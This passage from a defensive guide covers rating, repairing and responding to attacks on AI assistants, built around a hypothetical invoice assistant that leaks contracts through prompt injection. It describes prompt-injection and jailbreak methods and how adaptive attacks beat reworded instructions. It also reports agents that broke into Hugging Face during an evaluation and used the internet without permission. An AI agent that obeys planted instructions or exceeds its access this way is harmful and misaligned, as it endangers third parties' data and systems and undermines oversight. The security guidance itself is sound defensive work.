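OWASP's scheme is less useful for ranking findings. Its ten worked examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4 (Low to Critical), but after the uplift seven are Critical and three are High. These are examples of serious risks, but a company using the scheme might still find that nearly everything was urgent. OWASP warns against averaging the scores or ranking findings within a band. It also describes the 0.67 for strong protection as a provisional figure agreed by the scheme's designers, to be adjusted as organisations report results.

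Neither scheme includes the measured success rate. Microsoft considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, but OWASP's formula would score the leak 9.4 whether the attack worked 4% of the time or every time. The company should record the success rate next to the severity rating and use it to decide which of two Critical findings to fix first.

Experts can also disagree about the same flaw under the same scheme. For EchoLeak, GCVE lists a score of 9.3 (Critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (High) from NIST, both under an older version of CVSS. Both judged the attack easy and the loss of confidentiality high. Microsoft also judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and slightly affect data integrity, while NIST judged that it could do neither. A finding should therefore include the reasons for its rating.

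### Which repairs to try first

The most reliable fixes keep working even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. The table lists these first and the fixes that depend most on the model last.

| Repair | What still has to go right | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a permission | Ordinary access checks | Lost functions, and some engineering |
| Separate untrusted content from powerful tools | The boundary between the two, which software enforces | A redesign, and less flexibility |
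| Require human approval | A person notices the problem | Staff time and delay |
| Add a guardrail | The filter recognises the attack | Blocked legitimate work |
| Retrain the model | The model resists attacks that it has not seen | Money, weeks of work and a full new round of tests |
| Reword the instructions | The model obeys them | Almost nothing |

The search tool's permissions should be narrowed to the sender's own documents, so that the model has no other supplier's contract to leak. The assistant will no longer be able to compare suppliers' prices when it answers incoming mail, but it probably should not have had that ability.

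OWASP similarly recommends reducing an agent's autonomy, tools or memory when the uplift far exceeds the CVSS score, because patching the underlying flaw would barely lower the risk. In its example, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal, and the uplift raises the score from 2.1 to 7.1. The contract leak would score 8.7 even with no uplift, so the developers have to fix the flaw in the search tool as well as restrict the agent.

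Gruss blames EchoLeak on agents that handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", and thinks the long-term remedy is a redesign. The invoice assistant could use two separate models. The first, without tools, would read each email and fill in a form with an invoice number, an amount and a type of question from a fixed list. The second, with the tools, would see only the form. The evidence for such designs is encouraging, since Nasr and colleagues expected their attacks to fail in most scenarios against agents that commit to a plan before reading outside text. But the assistant could no longer handle requests that did not fit the form.

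Reddy and Gujral suggest marking outside text with tags and telling the model not to obey anything inside them. They present this as a strict partition, but the model can still ignore the tags, so it is the same kind of fix as rewording the instructions. They acknowledge that restricting Copilot's use of outside messages may make it miss relevant information.

**Human approval.** A clerk could check every reply before the assistant sends it. At 200 replies a day and 30 seconds each, this would take 100 minutes a day. A bigger problem is approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests by habit after a long run of harmless ones. If one reply a year were malicious, the clerk would see about 50,000 good replies for each bad one, and would probably stop reading closely.

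Approval works better when people get few requests and each one shows the facts they need. The company could require approval only for replies that quote a contract or go to a new address. Ordinary software should fill in the approval screen from the actual tool call, because a manipulated model may write a misleading summary. The company can measure fatigue by occasionally planting a bad draft and recording whether the clerk stops it.

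Microsoft had several filters and restrictions around Copilot, and EchoLeak got past all of them. Filters stop many attacks, but Anthropic's tests showed that they help much less against someone who can keep trying. They can also disrupt work by blocking legitimate replies. If a filter wrongly blocks 2% of the assistant's 200 daily replies, four people a day get no answer.

The provider usually decides whether to retrain a model. Retraining can make the model much harder to attack, but developers often overestimate the effect, as the adaptive attacks on MetaSecAlign showed. It may also change behaviour unrelated to the flaw, so earlier test results no longer apply.

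**Rewording the instructions** takes minutes, so it is a reasonable first step while the developers work on a better fix. It should not be the only repair for a serious finding, because adaptive attacks beat both of the prompt-rewording defences described earlier.

For the contract leak, the company should restrict the search tool first and then require approval for replies to new addresses. A filter on outgoing mail would be a useful third layer. If the company has only a week before launch, it could switch off automatic replies and let the assistant write drafts.

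### Retesting a repair

The testers should first replay the original attack. If it still worked 4% of the time, the chance of it failing 150 times in a row would be 0.96^150, or about 0.2%. A run of 150 failures is therefore strong evidence that the repair affected this attack, but it is little evidence that the repair would stop a differently worded email or an instruction in an attachment.

Testers then need to attack the new defence. They should know exactly what the developers changed and have at least as many attempts as in the first test. The developer who made the repair should not do this testing, because they will tend to try the attacks that the repair was meant to stop. EchoLeak shows why a fresh look is worthwhile, since Microsoft found more problems around the same flaw a month after the first attempted fix.

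How much testing is enough depends on the type of repair. If the search tool now checks the sender's rights, the testers can call it directly with a few dozen combinations of sender and document. They don't need to try each combination 150 times, because an ordinary access check returns the same result every time. For a new filter or new wording, they have to try hundreds of varied attacks, and even then the result applies only to attacks of that kind. Repairs near the top of the table therefore take less work to verify, which partly makes up for the engineering they need.

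Finally, the testers should check that the assistant still does its job. They can give it the same few hundred ordinary emails before and after the repair and compare how many it handles correctly.

### Accepting the remaining risk

After the repairs, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That should be a person who answers for the loss, not the developer or the tester. OWASP suggests a governance board that includes the heads of security, legal, privacy and risk, and a separate committee that classifies each agent as high, moderate or low risk. That may suit a bank, but in the company with the invoice assistant, the finance director and the head of security, who signed the test plan, could decide in half an hour.

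They should sign a short record that states:

- the original finding, the repair and the results of the retest
- what could still go wrong, and the largest plausible loss
- any repair that the company rejected, with the reason
- the name of the person who accepts the risk, and the date on which the acceptance ends

An end date on a risk acceptance prevents a temporary exception from becoming permanent. OWASP also recommends reassessing a system when it gets new tools, models, memory or outside connections, and when new kinds of attack appear. If the provider replaced the model in March, a risk acceptance signed in January would no longer be valid.

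### Reporting flaws to others

The contract leak is in the company's own software, so the company can repair it without telling the public. If the testers find a flaw in the provider's service or in a commercial mail product, they should report it privately to the vendor and agree with the vendor on when to publish. This practice, which Aim followed, is called coordinated disclosure.

A published flaw often gets a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list so that everyone can refer to it by the same identifier. Microsoft can issue CVE numbers for its own products, and it issued one for EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. CVE numbers traditionally help customers find out what to update, but Copilot's customers had nothing to install. Microsoft published the entry only for transparency, according to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows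 risk of AI agents*. The entry still gave other developers and security staff a documented case to check their own systems against.

Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems in March. It covers attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, but only if the attack works at least half the time. The threshold probably saves staff from investigating reports they cannot reproduce, but it is a poor measure of danger. An attack like the contract leak, which works 4% of the time, would not qualify, even though an attacker who kept trying would almost certainly succeed.

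Google's AI bug bounty program appears to exclude prompt injections that only change what the model writes, and to pay for those that harm another person. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections and jailbreaks are out of scope. But the qualifying examples in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* include a planted prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door, and another that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker.

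Bug bounties have grown, but companies complain of a flood of poor reports written with AI. OpenAI raised its maximum payout for exceptional critical findings to $172,000, including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private programme in July (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*), and Google froze its bounty for open-source software (Garland, 2026, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*). Private programmes are easier to manage, but they may shut out capable newcomers. Outsiders are probably most likely to be taken seriously if they submit a complete finding, with its settings and counts.

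### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

Companies often do not treat a jailbreak as a vulnerability. Microsoft classifies an attack that only influences a model's output as a content-related issue. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks that produce rude language or information that anyone could find with a search engine. For other flaws outside its listed categories, OpenAI looks for a direct path to user harm and a specific fix. Many jailbreaks meet neither condition, because they affect only the person who typed the prompt, and blocking that prompt leaves many variations available.

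A jailbreak defeats a protection that the provider built on purpose, and providers plainly care about jailbreaks on some subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get the model to answer five biological safety questions. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan brought the contest back in October with $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading models.

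It seems most sensible to judge a jailbreak by what the bypassed protection was meant to prevent. If an employee gets a company's invoice assistant to write a rude poem, the company can ignore it. But if the model's refusal is all that keeps the employee from reading confidential contracts, the jailbreak exposes a real vulnerability, which the company should fix by changing the access rules.

### Legal protection for researchers

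Researchers who test a system uninvited may break the law or the provider's terms of use. Many companies offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against people who follow their disclosure rules. The promise covers only what the company controls. Under OpenAI's bounty, for example, researchers who test connections to other companies' tools must also comply with those companies' terms.

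In May 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law. The policy does not stop companies from suing, and it does not apply in other countries. It also defines such research as work on security flaws, so protection is less certain for a researcher whose jailbreak the provider regards as a content issue. Anyone planning to test a system without a contract should first get written permission for that kind of test, or at least save a dated copy of the rules that invited it.

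## Preparing an incident response plan for AI systems

The company with the invoice assistant has fixed the contract leak and accepted the remaining risk. If a doctored email still gets through, someone will have to decide within minutes whether to switch the assistant off, which would leave the accounts department to answer 200 emails a day without it. The company should decide in advance, in an incident response plan, when to switch the assistant off and how the department will handle the emails.

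### NIST's guidance and what AI adds

The usual starting point is NIST's general guidance on incident response, SP 800-61, revised in April 2025 as *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The revision explains that when the previous version came out in 2012, incidents were fairly rare and organisations usually recovered within a day or two. A separate team could handle each incident and review it afterwards. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new version makes incident response part of everyday risk management.

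An incident response plan can divide the work into six functions. The first three are preparation. "Govern" means setting policy, "identify" means working out what the organisation has and what threatens it, and "protect" means putting safeguards in place. The other three, "detect", "respond" and "recover", are the response itself. Staff should pass on lessons as soon as they learn them, without waiting for the incident to end.

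Nelson and colleagues no longer give detailed instructions for handling an incident, because methods change too often and vary too much. They list what most incident response policies contain, including definitions, roles and powers, rules for setting priorities, and performance measures. The detailed steps go into playbooks, which are checklists for particular kinds of incident.

Most of this applies to AI systems unchanged. But the Japanese AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) argues that the NIST approach suits systems whose parts are fairly fixed, where designers can decide in advance what to log and isolate. An agent may choose different documents and tools for each task. The institute therefore judges readiness by observability (how well staff can see what the system did and why) and controllability (how precisely they can stop it). Staff need both,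 because they tend to shut down too much when they can't see inside the system, and without controls they can't stop a problem they can see.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* in October 2025. The framework keeps NIST's six functions and adds AI-specific tasks to each. Under "govern", for example, an organisation decides who may put a new model into service. Under "recover", it prepares to restore an earlier model or clear an agent's memory.

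The framework also has sample playbooks, which need adapting. The prompt injection playbook begins with a scan for known attack wording and ends if the scan finds nothing, so a newly worded attack would never trigger the response. A company should also let staff start the playbook based on the assistant's actions, such as sending a contract to a stranger.

NIST plans to cover AI more fully. At a workshop in May, Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026) proposed updating the guidance for attacks on AI and writing separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction. NIST's 2 November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists the update as future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the bulletin's term for AI.) NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) has already been published, but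 it covers agents that exceed their instructions without an attacker's involvement.

### The inventory

When news breaks of a malicious software release like LiteLLM's, the first thing to find out is whether the company runs it. An inventory should give the answer in minutes. For each AI system, it should list:

- the model, its version and its provider
- the standing instructions, with earlier versions
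- the data the system was trained on, if known, and the documents and memory it uses
- its tools, their permissions and the keys they use
- the software packages and outside services it depends on
- the person responsible for it, and the work that would stop without it

Nelson and colleagues recommend inventories that update automatically and include suppliers' services. These inventories also help uncover "shadow IT", software that employees use without approval. The Japanese institute recommends a "software bill of materials" for AI, a machine-readable list of a system's models, datasets and other components. It cautions that the list does not show how the system behaves in use.

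The inventory should also record what an attacker could reach through each kind of session. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues say in *When the Playbook Breaks* (2026) that mapping permissions and data routes in advance makes it much faster to judge how far an attack could have spread. In the repaired invoice assistant, an email from a stranger should give no access to contracts, while a clerk's session can reach all of them. Without that map, responders would have to work out the difference during the incident.

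### Incident classes and severity

The Coalition for Secure AI sorts incidents by whether they involve data, the model, its deployment, the infrastructure or users' interactions. Its summary uses different categories, including bias and declining accuracy. A small company can use fewer, as long as each leads to a different first response. The invoice assistant might need only four: manipulation through text, exposed data, stolen keys or compromised software, and a failure at the provider.

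Staff should be able to use the plan without first proving an attack. When a clerk first notices a wrong account number on a draft payment, nobody can tell whether it came from an attack or a mistake. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, 95% of which involved no attacker. Those incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before agents were common, so the share may be different now.

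Meghnagi and colleagues describe an OWASP method that rates an incident's severity from 1 (low) to 4 (critical) in five categories: the AI's performance, data and confidentiality, availability, reputation and money, and the effort needed for repair. The highest rating becomes the overall rating. If the assistant sent a supplier's prices to a competitor, the company might give ratings of 1, 3, 1, 3 and 2, in that order. The average is 2, but the incident counts as a 3 because a working mailbox doesn't reduce the harm to the supplier.

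Meghnagi and colleagues would also consider both what the system did and what it could have reached. For example, an assistant that has sent one strange email needs a fast response if it can still read every contract. When several incidents have the same rating, Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how critical the affected system is, how far the attack has got and how easily the organisation can recover. They advise against handling incidents in order of arrival.

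### Roles and the authority to switch off

Meghnagi and colleagues identify at least four natural owners of an AI incident: the security team, the AI platform team, the application owner, and the privacy or legal office. Each may assume another is handling it. The Coalition for Secure AI's responsibility table prevents this by making one role accountable for each activity. The incident commander is in charge of the response.

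| Activity | Does the work | Answers for it | Gives advice | Is kept informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring an incident | AI engineer | Incident commander | – | Legal, communications |
| Technical investigation | AI engineer | AI engineer | Incident commander | Legal, communications |
| Taking the model offline | AI engineer | Incident commander | Legal | Communications |
| Talking to outsiders | Communications | Legal | Incident commander | AI engineer |
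| Review afterwards | AI engineer | Incident commander | Legal, communications | – |

The coalition expects organisations to adapt the table, and the company with the invoice assistant would need to. The table gives no role to the head of accounts, who knows which payments can't wait, and it has no row for withdrawing a single tool. Consulting lawyers before taking a model offline may be sensible for a service with thousands of paying customers, but it would be a mistake if the assistant was sending out contracts at 2 a.m.

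Nelson and colleagues say that a policy should state which roles may disconnect or shut down technology. Senior managers may keep that power for critical services, but they may be travelling and hard to reach during an incident. For the invoice assistant, a better rule would let the engineer on duty or the head of accounts stop any part of it without asking permission, and let only the incident commander restart it. A late stop may lose a payment that the bank cannot recover, which is worse than the day of manual work an unnecessary stop would cause. Where a sudden stop could injure someone, the plan should instead require a safe handover first.

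Each role needs a deputy and a phone number that someone will answer at night. The engineer also needs the access rights to carry out the decision, and a backup way to log in if the incident affects the normal one. In a small company, one person may have to fill two roles, but whoever built the assistant should not decide alone whether it is safe to restart.

The company should also decide in advance whether responders may let an attack continue to study it. Nelson and colleagues warn that the attacker could use the delay to gain more access or reach other systems, and they recommend getting legal advice before allowing it. If the system handles payments, responders should stop the attack by default.

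### A short-term containment plan and a fallback

Brennen of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US government agencies, recommends preparing a short-term containment plan for every AI system before deploying it. The plan covers what to do with the system while investigators find out why it failed, which can take weeks. Microsoft adds that investigators may narrow down the contributing factors without ever isolating a single defect. The plan should therefore make restarting the system depend on test results, because a company that waits to find "the cause" might never restart it.

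The plan for the invoice assistant could have four steps, so that responders don't have to choose between doing nothing and switching everything off.

| Step | What stops | Who does the work instead |
|---|---|---|
| Hold outgoing mail | Automatic replies | A clerk checks and sends the assistant's drafts |
| Withdraw the payment tool | Draft payments | Clerks enter payments by hand |
| Disconnect the mailbox | All processing of new mail | Clerks read and answer the mail |
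| Switch off the assistant and cancel its keys | Everything | The accounts department works without it |

The last column lists the fallback, and the company should check that it has enough staff for it. If a clerk needs four minutes to answer an email, 200 emails take more than 13 hours, which is nearly a full day's work for two clerks. A company that moved those clerks to other jobs after the launch no longer has a fallback. It could arrange temporary help or decide which work can wait, for example by handling only payments due that week.

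A second AI assistant is a poor fallback if it uses the same provider, documents or keys, because the incident may affect it too. Nelson and colleagues advise coordinating incident response plans with business continuity plans, which cover how an organisation keeps working during a disruption. They also suggest considering how long each containment measure will last. An emergency workaround might need to end within hours and a temporary one within two weeks. Without a time limit, clerks could still be checking every draft a year later, long after approval fatigue had set in.

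### Which records to keep

Investigators depend on telemetry recorded during the incident because replaying an attack may not reproduce it. Meghnagi and colleagues say this telemetry should include at least the prompts, outputs, tool calls, document searches and the identity behind each interaction. The Coalition for Secure AI gives a longer list that includes model versions, retrieved documents and session numbers.

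| Record | Questions it answers |
|---|---|
| Prompts, including the standing instructions | What did the model read, and where was the attacker's text? |
| Outputs, exactly as the model produced them | What did the model say, and did it reveal anything confidential? |
| Model version and settings | Which model was running, and had anything changed? |
| Retrieved documents | Which documents could have carried the attack or leaked? |
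| Tool calls, with their values and results | What did the assistant do or try to do? |
| Identities | For whom was it acting, and with whose permissions? |
| Session numbers and times | Which records belong together, and when did the attack begin? |

When an AI assistant searches for documents, the software should record the search terms and the version number of each document returned, and keep old versions. The same search may return different documents a week later, and an attacker may have edited the original by then. If the assistant has a memory, the records should also show who or what caused each note to be saved.

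A single email may lead to a document search, three tool calls and a reply, each recorded by different software. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend giving these steps a shared identifier so that investigators can reconstruct the sequence. The identifier matters even more when one agent passes work to another, because each step may look harmless on its own. The coalition also recommends keeping the ordinary logs of connected web servers and databases, which may show that a tool did something other than what the assistant reported.

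If each email leads to five model calls, each involving about 200 kilobytes of text, storing the records takes one megabyte per email. At 200 emails a day, that is 200 megabytes a day and about 73 gigabytes a year, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. A service with a million such exchanges a day would produce a terabyte daily, and its owner would have to choose what to keep. The coalition advises setting retention goals while designing the system. Nelson and colleagues point out that storage costs include the hardware and software needed to read old records later.

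Privacy is the harder problem for the invoice assistant. Its prompts contain names, bank details and anything else people put in emails, so the log is another store of confidential data that a thief could steal. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend treating it as a sensitive archive, with strict access controls, a retention limit and masking where feasible. They add that a log is no use to investigators if the company may not legally keep it.

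Masking can destroy evidence. If the software replaces every account number with asterisks, investigators cannot see whether a number changed. Replacing each number with its own consistent code, and storing the key to the codes elsewhere, would let them spot a change without seeing the number.

A short retention period has a similar drawback. Meghnagi and colleagues describe a company that discovers a prompt injection attack three weeks after it began. If the company deletes its logs after 14 days, it no longer has those from the first week of the attack. The company with the invoice assistant might keep full text for 90 days, and tool calls and session numbers for a year, if its lawyers agree. The assistant's account should have no access to these logs, so an attacker who controls the assistant cannot read or delete them.

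Investigators who may want to use another AI model to search the logs should arrange this beforehand too. Meghnagi and colleagues warn that a model's safety training may make it refuse to analyse malicious text, and suggest having an approved alternative ready, such as an open model in an isolated environment. The coalition adds that attackers can target AI investigation tools, so a planted instruction might manipulate the investigator's model as well.

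### What the provider has to do

The coalition makes providers responsible for the model's basic robustness and safety training, standard guardrails and the computers that run the model. Deployers, which it calls "consumers", manage the prompts and the information the model receives, filter the application's inputs and outputs, monitor compliance and detect incidents. This division is reasonable, but an investigation may need evidence from both.

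The Japanese institute illustrates the problem with an invented case. A company's planning agent reads an outside report that contains a planted instruction, and ships goods from a warehouse in the middle of the night. The model's developer says the model is working normally. The firm that supplied the agent says the agent received an unexpected command. The company has too few records to establish the cause, and management goes back to a system that people operate.

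The company using the invoice assistant can find out which email arrived, which documents the assistant opened and what its tools did. It can't determine on its own whether someone tampered with the provider's model, whether an intruder read prompts on the provider's servers, why one of the provider's filters let a message through, or whether other customers suffered the same attack. Nelson and colleagues note that a service provider may detect an attack earlier than any single customer because it can compare events across all of them. But the provider may see a request to use a tool without knowing whether the payment went ahead.

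The contract should therefore cover:

- a contact for security incidents who answers outside office hours
- how soon the provider reports its own incidents and changes to the model
- which records the provider keeps, for how long, and how to ask it to preserve them
- what help it gives investigators
- which emergency actions it may take without asking, such as suspending the account
- what it may tell other customers about the incident

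A small customer may have to accept standard terms that include little of this. It should then keep fuller records of its own and write down which questions it could not answer. A deployer that cannot rule out a compromised model should have a second provider's model tested and ready, if the work is important enough to justify the cost. NIST's November bulletin lists coordination among developers, deployers and users as another area for future work, so companies can't yet rely on a standard division of duties.

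### Contacts and prepared messages

Nelson and colleagues describe four kinds of communication: coordinating responders, formally notifying those affected, speaking to the public, and sharing information with other organisations. Each needs a named person, a contact list and a draft message. Some notifications have legal deadlines, so the plan should name the person who checks them and list where to find the current rules.

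If the invoice assistant were compromised, the most urgent message would go to suppliers. It could ask them to ignore recent emails about bank details and to confirm any change by calling a number they already have. Staff should not send it from the assistant's mailbox, which the attacker may control. A draft message to the provider should have spaces for the time, the model version and the session numbers, which its engineers will need to find the right records.

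The drafts should leave room for uncertainty. On the first day, the company may know only that the assistant sent three emails it should not have sent. The company can report this without promising that no other data has left, a promise it might have to retract a week later.

### Testing the plan

Few organisations seem to have tested whether they could stop their AI systems. ISACA (2026), an association for auditors, security staff and related professions, polled more than 3,400 people. Asked how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system during a security incident, 56% did not know, 32% said within an hour and 7% said it would take longer. Only 43% were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to managers or regulators. According to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, 12% said that their organisation had a documented process for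 shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly.

The 56% probably overstates the problem, because not knowing is different from being unable, and the respondents included auditors and privacy staff, who might never have to shut down a system. The 32% may be too optimistic, though, because at least 20 of those 32 percentage points came from people without a regularly tested process. ISACA also sells AI training and qualifications, which gives it a reason to emphasise poor preparation.

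**Tabletop discussions** are the cheapest exercise. A facilitator describes an incident in stages, and the participants say what they would do. Brennen's version is a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend a scenario in which a planted instruction makes an assistant retrieve confidential documents and send them out. For the invoice assistant, the facilitator could begin with a phone call from a puzzled supplier and reveal the log entries only if someone asks for them. The provider should take part if it is willing, because many of the hard questions will be for its staff.

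**Technical drills** test whether people can do what they described. The testers could send a harmless doctored invoice to the test copy, then ask an engineer who knows nothing about it to find the email, the documents and every resulting action using only the logs. Another drill could restore the assistant's memory and document index from a backup.

Shutdown time runs from when someone reports the problem to the assistant's last action in the logs. Stopping the clock when the engineer presses the shutdown button would miss any jobs still in the queue. If the assistant answers 25 emails an hour, a 40-minute shutdown allows about 17 more replies. The company should time each step of the containment plan separately, first on a copy of the system and then on the live system at a quiet hour, with clerks ready to take over.

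Some signs that a plan exists only on paper are easy to check:

- A person named in it has left, or nobody answers the emergency number.
- The engineer on duty doesn't have the password for the controls.
- Nobody can say which model version was running last Tuesday.
- The clerks have never worked without the assistant since its launch.
- The last exercise found problems that nobody has the job of fixing.
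- The plan is stored only on a system that the shutdown would make unavailable.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends tabletop exercises every quarter. The company has only one assistant, so two a year would probably be enough, plus a timed shutdown before launch and after any major change to the model, tools or permissions. Meghnagi and colleagues' 90-day programme starts with the inventory and logs, moves on to playbooks and owners, and leaves the first tabletop exercise until the third month. That order may suit a company whose AI systems are already running. The invoice assistant has not launched yet, so the company can hold its first exercise while it is still easy to add a missing log or a separate switch for the mail tool.

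## Responding to an attack on an AI system

The response to an attack on an AI system has the same eight steps as the response to an ordinary computer break-in: noticing the attack, confirming it, judging its severity, preserving evidence, containing it, removing the cause, restoring service and learning from what happened. The steps overlap, and with an AI system it often makes sense to contain an attack before confirming it.

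### Noticing and confirming

An attack may leave the user with an ordinary answer. In Gray Swan's 2026 competition, participants had to keep the harmful action out of the agent's final reply, and thousands of attempts succeeded. Network monitoring may also miss an attack. Meghnagi and colleagues point out that when someone manipulates a chatbot into revealing another user's data, the network traffic looks like any other successful request. They suggest watching for changes in behaviour, such as odd sequences of tool calls or a burst of refusals followed by a request that succeeds.

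Victims sometimes learn of an attack only from outsiders. Two companies whose systems Anthropic's models had entered during tests noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, according to the Chinese newspaper article *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026). A company should therefore make sure that a phone call from a puzzled supplier reaches the people who can read the logs.

Staff may also see a warning and misjudge it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents in an evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A month before the alert, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission.

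Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible only on 20 July. It later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

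Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a stricter rule that OpenAI announced in August. Staff must pause the training run or evaluation if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. The people who want to continue now have to show that continuing is safe. The company using the invoice assistant could hold the assistant's outgoing mail as soon as an alert arrives, because a half-hour hold would delay only about a dozen replies.

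A failed replay does not rule out an attack, so Meghnagi and colleagues recommend reconstructing the event from the logs. Replays can still help test explanations, but only in an isolated copy of the system, since a successful replay on the live system would be a second attack.

### Severity and evidence

Meghnagi and colleagues judge what an attacker could have reached by looking at the documents the system could retrieve, the tools it could use and any other systems that trusted its output. Responders can easily overlook the last of these. If the accounting package has already imported a payment that an invoice assistant drafted, switching off the assistant will not stop the payment. Responders can start with the worst plausible rating and lower it once they have used the logs to rule something out.

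The Coalition for Secure AI advises making forensic copies before containment, including copies of the search index and the model's weights, and recording who has held each piece of evidence. But copying a large index might take an hour, during which the assistant could send more invoices to a thief. It seems better to copy first only when a containment step would destroy evidence. Holding outgoing mail destroys no evidence, so responders can do it immediately. Clearing the assistant's memory might erase the only copy of a planted note, so they should copy the memory first. A company that rents its model cannot copy the weights, but it can ask the provider to keep that version of the model and the relevant records.

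An attack usually succeeds only if an outsider's text reaches the model, the model follows it, the standing instructions don't rule out the action, and a permission allows it. Investigators can test each of these conditions separately.

| Possible contributor | Record to examine | Test in an isolated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Documents and saved notes that the model read in that session | Remove the suspect text |
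| Model | The version in use, and the date it last changed | Give the same input to the previous version |
| Instructions | The wording in force, and its history of edits | Restore the previous wording |
| Permissions | Tool calls, and the identity behind each | Withdraw the permission that the attack used |

Investigators should change one thing at a time and repeat each test often enough to compare success rates. Suppose a planted message works 6% of the time with the current instructions and 1% with last month's. The new wording made the attack more likely to succeed, but the attack also needed the message and the permission it used. Removing either of those would stop the attack, so stopping it in a test does not prove that investigators have found the only cause.

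Asking the assistant why it sent the invoices is a poor way to investigate, because it will generate a new explanation that may be plausible and wrong. Any reasoning the model logged at the time is better evidence, but Fortune notes that research has shown such reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's goals.

The coalition adds that investigators should check whether users' input goes into future training data. If the company plans to fine-tune its assistant on old correspondence, someone has to remove the attacker's email from that collection too.

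### Containment by type of system

How to contain an attack depends on where it can persist and what the system can do. The table builds on the Coalition for Secure AI's recommendations for each kind of system.

| System | Contain by | Copy first | What may still do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | Blocking the attacker's account; stricter filters on questions and answers | The conversation and settings | The same attack from a new account or in new words |
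| Chatbot with memory | Separating sessions; switching memory off, then resetting it | All saved notes and conversation history | False information that users have already acted on |
| Chatbot with retrieval | Quarantining the suspect source; checking what the search returns | The index and the version of each document | Copies in caches, summaries and other indexes |
| Agent | Withdrawing tools; cutting permissions; cancelling queued jobs | The queue, tool calls and memory | Completed actions; messages to other agents |

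For a plain chatbot, the coalition also suggests reducing the randomness of the answers. This is probably weak protection, because changing the randomness had little effect on single responses in the Microsoft team's experiment.

Resetting memory is more effective, but it deletes every legitimate note. If responders can tell from the logs when the attacker's note appeared, they can restore a copy of the memory from before then and lose only the later notes.

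The invoice assistant has memory, retrieval and tools, so a complete response would use most of the table. Responders should disable the tools first. A false note or document can do little further damage while the assistant cannot send mail or draft payments, so investigators have time to find every copy.

### Disabling tools, rolling back or shutting down

| Measure | Speed | Lost service | Lost evidence |
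|---|---|---|---|
| Disable a tool | Minutes, if the developers built a switch | One function | Almost none; the logs can still record further attempts |
| Roll back the model | Minutes if the company hosts the model and has kept the old version; otherwise up to the provider | Usually little, but answers may change throughout the service | The suspect version, unless someone saves it |
| Shut down the whole system | Seconds to minutes, plus any queued jobs | Everything | Unsaved conversations and anything else held only in working memory |

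Disabling a tool is usually the best first step. Clerks need far less time to check the invoice assistant's drafts than to do all its work, so the company can reasonably hold outgoing mail when it only suspects an attack. It would want stronger evidence before shutting the assistant down entirely.

Responders understand an incident least when it begins, so they may disable the wrong tool. A full shutdown is safer if they cannot tell which permissions the attacker is using, if someone has stolen the system's keys, or if disabling individual tools does not work.

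Rolling back the model makes sense after a bad update or poisoned fine-tuning. It is a poor first response to prompt injection, because the older version may follow the same injected instructions. It can also bring back weaknesses that the newer version fixed.

### Removing the cause, restoring service and learning

Containment limits the damage but may leave the cause in place. To remove the cause, responders may have to delete poisoned text and rebuild the index, replace the model, correct the standing instructions or narrow a permission. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend rerunning a standing set of attacks and ordinary tasks before restoring the service.

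The coalition advises restoring service in stages, with extra monitoring and management approval at important points. The company can begin with the least dangerous function. For example, the invoice assistant could answer questions about payment dates for a week before it drafts any payments.

The coalition wants a review within one or two weeks after the incident ends. The reviewers should decide whether the incident came from a design flaw, a badly built control, a mistake in operation or a new kind of attack, because each calls for a different remedy. They should also turn the incident into tests. OpenAI did so after limited internal use of a long-running model produced failures that its earlier evaluations had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, began monitoring whole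 sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

### Five short response plans

The coalition's sample playbooks cover prompt injection and several kinds of poisoning, but not stolen weights or a compromised software package. The plans below cover all of these, along with agents that exceed their limits.

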